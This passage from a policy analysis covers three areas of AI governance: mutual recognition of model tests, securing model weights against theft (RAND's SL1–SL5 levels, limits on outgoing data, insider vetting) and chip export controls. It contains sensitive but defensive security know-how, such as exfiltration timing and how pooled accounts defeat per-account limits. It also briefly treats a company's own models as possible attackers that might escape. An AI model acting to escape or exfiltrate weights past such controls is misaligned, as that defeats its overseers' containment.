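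Some countries have far more testing expertise than others. When Australia signed an agreement with the UK in May to share testing methods, its own institute was still being set up, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Countries with few specialists would gain most from accepting others' results because they can't test every model, but they are least able to tell a good report from a bad one. They could share a small review team, or focus on checks the lead authority is likely to neglect, such as tests in local languages.

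Results also go out of date. If recognition takes nine weeks and the developer produces a new version every twelve, the newest version lacks a recognised result three-quarters of the time. Better software tools can make an old result misleading, a problem that Singapore's institute examined for the network. A recognised result should therefore name the version, safeguards and tools that the authority tested, and have an expiry date.

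For small updates, the developer could submit a short comparison with the tested version, much as aviation authorities handle minor design changes. New attack methods are harder to plan for because they can suddenly invalidate a result. An authority that discovers one would have to warn its partners immediately, and each partner would need the power to suspend its recognition of the affected results without the others' agreement.

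## Protecting model weights from theft

A recognised test result covers one version of a model, with the safeguards that the testers saw. A thief who copies the weights can remove those safeguards, run the model where nobody monitors the requests, and pass on copies that no regulator can recall.

Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with a few hundred chips could use a stolen model to search for software flaws, though not to serve millions of customers.

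According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. A Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access, not foreign spies.

A stolen model normally falls behind as newer ones appear. That might change if a model could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to train its successors. IFP expects foreign adversaries to make stealing such a model's weights a priority.

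### RAND's five levels

RAND's report introduced the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that many later proposals use. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a developer's defences can probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, estimated how feasible each was for attackers with different resources, and worked out which defences each level needs.

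| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security software, restricted access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disloyal staff | No direct reading of the weights, staff vetting, continuous penetration testing, two independent layers of defence |
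| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computation, about 100 security staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network or purpose-built hardware that cannot release the weights, armed guards, eight layers |

Each level adds to the defences of the one below, so SL4 includes everything in the three lower levels. A layer is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed.

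RAND meant the lists as a guide for security teams and did not present them as a standard for inspectors to enforce. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks by such states.

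The scale also leaves out a developer's secret training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for these methods, which it says can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A competitor who learned them would still have to pay for training, so protecting the weights is probably more urgent.

### Where the companies stand

According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers have not said publicly which security level they have reached, and weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2.

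Developers' public statements about their security mostly describe their aims. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It designed them to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, so they fell somewhat short of SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets targets on RAND's scale, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the company has met them. In their December 2026 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but not by how much.

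IFP wrote in 2026 that well-resourced state-backed groups can steal model weights and that AI companies cannot currently stop them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that new data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Both are judgments by policy researchers, not the results of inspections, so a coalition that wanted a common minimum standard would first have to find out how well each company protects its weights.

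Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST has drafted a guideline on AI data centre security. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop that included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a set of additional requirements for SL5. IFP wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidelines for companies trying to reach SL4 or SL5.

### Restricting access to the weights

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. At SL3, RAND would allow up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. Everyone else, including customers, could only send text in and get text back. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others considered that unnecessary or unrealistic.

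These restrictions would slow safety research as well as product development. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives the user the full weights, so SL3 would allow it only on an isolated network. Outside evaluators who need a model without safeguards would have to accept the same restrictions as staff.

Training also produces many copies of a model's weights. Developers regularly save the unfinished model as a checkpoint so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run that saved one every six hours and kept them all would leave 360 copies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints.

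Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use as well. An isolated part of the processor creates the key and never releases it. This part decrypts the weights internally, runs only code that auditors have approved, and sends out only the model's answer. An administrator who controlled the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data.

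RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step. But in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further, with a design for SL5 facilities. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. It is for running finished models, so a developer would still need another way to protect the weights during training.

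### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights take up far more space than the text a model sends to any one customer. A developer can therefore make theft slower by narrowing the connections out of a data centre. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, slightly more than the 400-billion-parameter example model would occupy at two bytes per parameter. At 100 megabits per second, copying it out takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

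At 1 megabit per second, copying 1 terabyte of model weights takes about 93 days. A thief with a much faster connection could finish over a weekend, but the slower transfer would give the security team three months to notice the unusual flow of data and stop it.

Compression shortens that time. Many models still work well with four bits per weight instead of 16, which would reduce the file to 250 gigabytes and the transfer to 23 days. Some models also consist of specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the compressed file could be transferred in under six days. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

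A limit on each connection is also much weaker when there are several. Four data centres holding the same model, each limited to 1 megabit per second, could together release the whole compressed file in about six days. Staff allowances also add up. In one of RAND's examples, at most 50 approved researchers have accounts, each with an allowance of one gigabyte a month. Removing the compressed file through one account would take almost 21 years, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could do it in five months.

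At Security Level 4 (SL4), RAND would limit the total data leaving a protected site across all its connections, perhaps to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. Even a copy compressed to 250 gigabytes would take five years to transfer.

It would also leave the developer almost unable to sell the model's output from that site. If a token takes about four bytes, a year's 50 gigabytes would hold 12.5 billion tokens, which would bring in less than $1.6 million at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview's output. The developer could serve more customers from more sites, but it would then have more copies of the model to guard.

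RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to be both ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right probably depends on the system. A research cluster can tolerate a tight limit because most of its data stays inside, while a public service has to rely more on monitoring and on connections that can return only text.

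All such limits depend on dangerous models being large. A 30-billion-parameter model, like the distilled copy in the earlier compute example, would compress to 15 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it out in about 33 hours at 1 megabit per second.

### Staff, testing and suppliers

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. At SL3, a company would check the background of every employee and screen those with access to the weights every six months. It would also train staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on cases where employees were convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of them, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. For SL4, RAND recommends checks like those the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also recommends that companies vet their investors.

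Vetting could exclude many researchers, because the AI industry recruits worldwide. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are not citizens. A rule that effectively excluded Chinese-born researchers might keep out a few spies, but it would also send skilled people to competitors.

Penetration testing means hiring specialists to try to break in. At SL3, RAND proposes giving an outside team the system's design, its code and an employee's login. The team would test each layer separately, and if any layer failed, the whole system would be counted as failing. At SL4, the company would also run software inside the protected system that constantly tries to contact the internet, to check that the isolation works.

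The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to count the company's own models among the possible attackers. IFP points out that testing future models inside a secure cluster would reduce the risk that they escape.

Physical security starts with guards and locked rooms, and at higher levels includes bans on phones and other devices near the weights. FAI finds that, except for classified sites, current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

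Suppliers are harder to control. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) requires a code audit of all hardware, and in 2024 these audits were especially lacking for network cards and AI chips. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review too, because it depends on so many other programs. Several countries make parts of each AI server, so allied governments could usefully share these audits.

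### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Most of these defences rely on cryptography, so the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 could affect weight security. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

Symmetric encryption, the usual way to protect stored data, uses the same key to lock and unlock a file. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a key over an open network, and related methods let a company sign its software so that others can check where it came from. The post-quantum standards that the companies want everyone to adopt replace the public-key methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's December 2 advice to operators of national security systems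 also began with an inventory of public-key algorithms.

This suggests that weights travelling between data centres are more exposed than weights on an encrypted disk, provided the disk's key doesn't depend on an older public-key method. Signed software updates are also more exposed, as are the signatures that protected chips use to prove they are running approved code.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack affected no system in use.

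Upgrading to quantum-resistant encryption does not protect data that an attacker has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). If a state recorded a transfer of weights in 2026 and learned to decrypt it in 2029, the model might be commercially worthless by then, but it would still be dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

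Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The deadline for US federal agencies is 2030. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among eight companies that supported a faster move. Their support matters because AI developers rent computing power from these companies, and a developer's weights remain exposed until its provider has upgraded too.

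The new standards may need replacing as well. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company found no practical way to break either but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them in the long run. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who was more hopeful. Green said in July that AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

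A security rule should therefore require developers to be able to change algorithms quickly, rather than require a specific algorithm. Changing algorithms will be hardest on specialised hardware with built-in keys. DiMolfetta reports that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

The discovery also makes the unreleased models more attractive to steal. The companies can keep their methods secret, but a thief with the weights might get the model to find the same weaknesses.

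### What a common rule would add

Existing laws leave most decisions about weight security to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice lets each company define the attackers it aims to stop, as long as those include outside non-state attackers and insiders, which is close to the aim of SL3.

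The company proposals are only slightly more specific. In his June essay, Amodei calls for strong security standards, regular penetration testing and work with government against major attackers. The framework released with the essay extends the duty to the whole development environment. Developers would publish an outline of their security programme and give a government agency the details on request. Neither document specifies a security level in its main recommendations.

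A coalition could require SL3 for every covered model, and SL4 for the models that tests show to be most dangerous. Requiring SL5 now would probably amount to a ban on selling a model online, since RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. New data centres should have to meet the higher standard sooner than old ones. IAPS notes that security is cheaper to build in from the start, and that some features can't be added later.

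Someone would also have to check compliance, but a detailed report on a company's defences would help an attacker. National inspectors could visit the site and tell other members only the security level the company reached, the inspection date and any deadline for repairs. The other members would have to trust those inspectors, but they could send their own cleared specialists to join some of the penetration tests.

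Intelligence agencies could give companies information they lack. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states, so a company that plans only for known attacks will be poorly prepared for these states. Agencies could warn companies about particular campaigns, recommend suppliers and help vet staff. For a developer such as Mistral, access to American warnings could be one of the main benefits of France joining the coalition.

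Governments could also provide secure facilities. IFP recommends a prototype SL4 or SL5 cluster to which an American company could transfer very sensitive weights if necessary. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial facility and $277–345 million for a larger one. The cluster could also host classified tests. But a transfer would give the government custody of a company's most valuable property, so the law would have to specify who could order one and on what grounds.

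Requiring the same security standards at data centres abroad may be the most valuable part of a common rule. IAPS expects companies to build many data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and considers those sites especially vulnerable. Suppose a developer keeps the same model at five sites, each with an independent 2% chance of theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 10%. If the risk at one site is 20% instead, the total rises to about 26%, and even perfect security at the other four would only reduce it to 20%.

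The government of a country that hosts model weights may itself try to steal them. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. A coalition could ban its most dangerous models from such countries, or allow them only in protected hardware that the host government cannot open.

### Cost and the limits of private security

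Lost research time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Researchers at SL4 would wait for approvals, work without familiar software and face limits on moving data. Even $345 million is small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that data centre operators plan to spend each year, though commercial sites would be far larger than IFP's prototype.

Suppose these restrictions slowed the coalition's research by 10%, a loss of 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose they also cut the yearly chance of a theft that erased a 12-month lead from 20% to 5%. The expected yearly loss from theft would fall from 2.4 months to 0.6, saving 1.8 months, so the coalition would gain 0.6 months overall. If the chance of theft fell only to 15%, the coalition would lose 0.6 months overall. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm that someone could do with a stolen model. Including that harm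 would strengthen the case for security.

A company that adopted the restrictions alone would bear the burden while its competitors shared the benefit, as in the two-country example. A common minimum would largely prevent this inside the coalition.

A private company probably still cannot stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND also lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so moving the weights to a government site would not guarantee their safety.

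SL4 would still be worth having. RAND estimates that leading states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer that stops most standard operations forces a state to use one of its top-priority operations, and may delay the theft until the model matters less.

Some thefts would probably succeed anyway, and the coalition's other members would need to know quickly. The 15 days that Anthropic's framework allows for reporting a theft would be too long for a model like Mythos Preview, because hospitals, banks and power companies in every member country would need to start patching their software at once.

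## Controlling the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment

Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and training a new one takes far more chips. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, so there is more evidence about chip controls than about compulsory testing or weight security.

### From a design to a working processor

Engineers design a chip with specialised software, most of which comes from American companies. A factory then builds the circuit in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, and a third machine etches away the unwanted material.

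The wavelength of the light used to print a chip largely determines how fine its pattern can be. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that made most advanced chips before EUV use 193 nanometres. A factory with only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer several times with shifted patterns, but this is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI processors this way.

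The processor also needs fast memory beside it. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips, and a packaging plant mounts the stacks and the processor on a shared base.

China depends on foreign suppliers much more for some chipmaking steps than for others. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard needed for advanced chips. It finds no clear Chinese substitute for ASML's lithography machines. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says China also cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

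| Step | Governments best placed to block it | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | Huawei and others design their own chips |
| Lithography | Netherlands for EUV and advanced DUV, Japan for some DUV | None comparable for advanced chips |
| Deposition, etching and inspection | United States, Japan | Good etching and deposition tools, in limited numbers |
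| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC, without EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Small-scale production |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Domestic plants |

The United States also has some leverage over the stages of chip production that other countries lead, because Dutch and Japanese machines contain American parts and the factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American tools.

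### How an export control works

An export-control law starts with a list of goods, software and technology, each with a technical description. A company that wants to send a listed item to certain countries must apply for a licence. Depending on the stated policy, officials may refuse by default, approve by default or judge each case separately. Other rules apply to particular end users, such as a named Chinese chip factory, and may require a supplier to get a licence to send them even ordinary goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system.

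American law also applies to goods that never enter the United States. One rule covers foreign products with more than a certain share of controlled American content, normally 25% for exports to China. Suppose a Japanese company sells a $10 million machine that contains $500,000 of controlled American parts. The share is 5%, so the rule doesn't apply, but it would if the threshold were zero.

The foreign direct product rule can cover an item with no American parts if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment to make it. This lets the United States require a licence when a distributor in Singapore sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer.

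American officials can't inspect a Dutch factory without Dutch consent, so enforcement depends on the penalties a foreign company could face. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. But the company's government may order it to ignore those threats. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that chip controls are different because they threaten the sales of a few companies, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply.

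### Measuring a chip's performance

The American rules give each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The score is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs half as many operations per second on them. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

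The US rule of October 2023 set its main threshold at a total processing performance score of 4,800. The H100's score is more than three times that, and the H20's is about half. The rule also considers the score per square millimetre of chip area, so that a company can't avoid the threshold by selling many small, powerful chips.

TPP is a good guide to training speed. The example model's 90-day training run would take about 25,000 chips as fast as the H100, or about 167,000 H20s running equally efficiently.

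The score is a much weaker guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. To write one token for one user, the chips must read every weight in use from memory, so memory speed often sets the limit. If the example model takes up one byte per weight, eight H20s, which each read 4 terabytes per second, could write at most 80 tokens per second. Eight H100s, at 3.35 terabytes per second each, could write about 67. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, but the H20 was still very useful even though its score was half the legal limit.

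Since January 15, 2026, BIS (2026) has reviewed license applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It previously presumed that it would deny these applications, and it still presumes this for more powerful chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | 2023 policy for China | Policy since January 2026 |
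|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the main line | Within both limits |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Presumed refusal | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Presumed refusal | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Presumed refusal | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* points out that the MI325X falls just within both limits, and BIS names it and the H200 as examples. The government seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limits above them.

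### From the 2022 rule to the H200 licences

The first American rule, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections, so Nvidia could legally sell it in China. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and so covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20.

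Controls on equipment developed unevenly because three governments had to act. The Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, but Japan did not begin controlling 23 types of equipment until July 2023, and the Netherlands did not begin requiring export licenses for advanced DUV machines until that September. Chinese factories stocked up in the interval. In early 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales, though many of these machines were for making older kinds of chip. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to its controls, and exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the broadest part of the equipment rule.

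The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to giving a coalition of allies special access. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, about 120 other countries faced limits on quantity, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. The rule split the EU, placing ten members in the favoured group and 17 outside it. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

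Policy towards China then loosened. The administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant them. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, and the January rule put this into effect. The rule also requires that Chinese buyers screen their customers and that independent American laboratories test the chips (BIS, 2026).

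Few chips reached China at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May, but the records marked them "Approved, not shipped". If all the approved chips performed like H200s, they could train 35 copies of the example model at once. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the official in charge told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

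China's own import licences were part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those sales would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

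### The MATCH and AI Overwatch bills

Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as its main targets. As first introduced, the bill would ban exports of DUV machines to anywhere in China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

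A revised text from April, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the procedure in more detail:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies identify equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at a comparable standard. They also identify the factories there that make advanced chips.
2. The agencies ask allied suppliers to control that equipment for the whole of each country of concern. Allies would also presume refusal for any sale to the listed factories, and require licences for repairs there.
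3. After 240 days, the agencies tell Congress which allies have complied. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, for allies that are taking verifiable steps.
4. For any ally that has not complied, the United States applies its own controls to that country's equipment.
5. The agencies can lift those controls when the ally adopts matching ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

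The text would cover equipment with any amount of controlled American content. It would also cover equipment containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, and almost every modern machine contains one. Under this text the bill would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk presents it as close to permanent.

The procedure is similar to Trager and colleagues' idea of writing penalties into law in advance, but the United States alone writes the standard, judges whether other countries have met it and imposes the penalty. Allies cannot appeal or hold the United States to the same rule, even though it loosened its own chip controls in January.

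The repair provisions may be the most important part of the bill. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, and they keep engineers there full time. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year without this servicing. ChinaTalk itself is less sure, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the same work for a different employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers that provide the light for DUV machines, though a Beijing company makes some.

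The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), and would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. BIS already presumes that it will refuse export licenses for Blackwell chips, so the Act would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so Blackwell might be well behind the best chips by the time the ban ended.

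Neither bill is law yet. On December 8 the House published the text of the annual defence bill, which contains both, and a third bill on tracking chips to prevent smuggling. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it within days. They quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said negotiators had softened MATCH. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy.

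The bills gained support after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over whether the company's chips had been diverted to China. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so including them in one makes enactment likely but not certain. In 2025 Nvidia, with help from the White House, had a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

### What sharing inside and denial outside would require

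Amodei's June essay proposes denying chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. This would require every member that controls part of the supply chain to put the same items on its export control list, apply the same licensing policy to the same destinations, and cover spare parts, software updates and repairs. If the Netherlands refused to sell China a new machine but Japan sold it the parts to keep an old one running, the Dutch would lose the sale and China would still have chipmaking capacity.

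The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export lists, is the obvious forum for agreeing on chip controls, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so Russia can block new controls. EU governments share a common list, but they issue their own licences and can add national controls, as the Netherlands did for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. A coalition could therefore coordinate national laws without a treaty, but a change of government in one member country could open a gap.

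Members could share freely only with a general exemption from export licensing. The United States has had a small one since 2024, for certain advanced chipmaking and quantum items sent to countries with equivalent export controls. Eligibility depends only on a country's export rules, so a country could qualify without testing any AI models. A coalition could extend the exemption to AI chips and add its own conditions on testing and weight security.

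Members would also have to stop buyers from passing chips on, since a chip that entered the group freely could leave through the member with the weakest controls. They would need rules for data centres on their territory that are owned by companies from outside the group or rent computing power to them.

A country exempt from export licensing might still not get the chips it wants, because Nvidia decides whose orders to fill first when it can't meet demand, and the largest American customers have the most money. A country such as Finland or South Korea might reasonably ask for guaranteed supply in return for giving up sales to China. Guaranteeing that supply would require contracts or subsidies in addition to export law.

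### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to an allied chip group. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals to chip factories. By June it had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among them. Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

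On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) names its five working groups:

- innovation policy
- adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
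- technology security and resilience

The last group is the closest to export controls. The declaration also defines the sensitive technologies that members should protect from improper transfer, including materials, components, software and know-how. This definition could help them agree on a common list later. But according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Each government would have to decide later on any restrictions.

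The signatories do not include the Netherlands, which controls the most important chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed; they are not democracies but have money and energy for data centres. The declaration does not make access to chips depend on testing models or protecting weights, so it falls short of the coalition Amodei described.

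In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had provided or the department had spent.

### Have the controls preserved a lead?

The strongest evidence that the controls work concerns manufacturing. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total processing performance. The comparison omits other chipmakers in both countries, including Google and Amazon, which are making more of their own chips. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

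These are forecasts, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers. Huawei's output could also rise even as its share falls. If Nvidia's production tripled in 2027, 2% of it would be one and a half times what Huawei made in 2026. China might then have enough chips for a few very large training runs, even while it fell further behind in serving customers.

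It's also hard to tell how much of the gap the controls caused. China spent heavily on chips for years before 2022 and was still far behind, which suggests that a gap would exist anyway. The best evidence that the controls widened it is that executives at leading Chinese AI companies have blamed them for their shortage of computing power. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Such executives might exaggerate to win help from their government, but Chinese officials usually argue that the controls are futile.

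The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead and calls such estimates uncertain. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would take more than three years to match the rival's current models. Chinese developers are much closer than that, so something other than domestically made chips is helping them.

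Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' progress to their talent, to loopholes in the controls, including smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, and to copying American models through distillation. It believes that closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This may well be right, but it makes the case for controls hard to test, because supporters could take a wide gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and a narrow gap as evidence that they need tightening. A sceptic can explain the same facts by saying that China concentrates its chips in a few companies, research spreads quickly, and computing power matters less than Anthropic thinks.

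### Self-sufficiency and lost sales

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. James reports that by August 2026 domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market and the H200 had come too late to matter much. Nvidia's Huang has long argued for looser controls, and BIS made a related argument for the January rule, that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

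China's response to the American offer of H200s weakens the case for selling it more chips. China limited how many its companies could import, which suggests that its government wants self-sufficiency whether or not American chips are available. The controls may have helped persuade the Chinese government that foreign supply was unreliable, but removing them would not restore that trust. The United States has reversed its policy on the H20 and then the H200, so a Chinese company would be unwise to depend on either.

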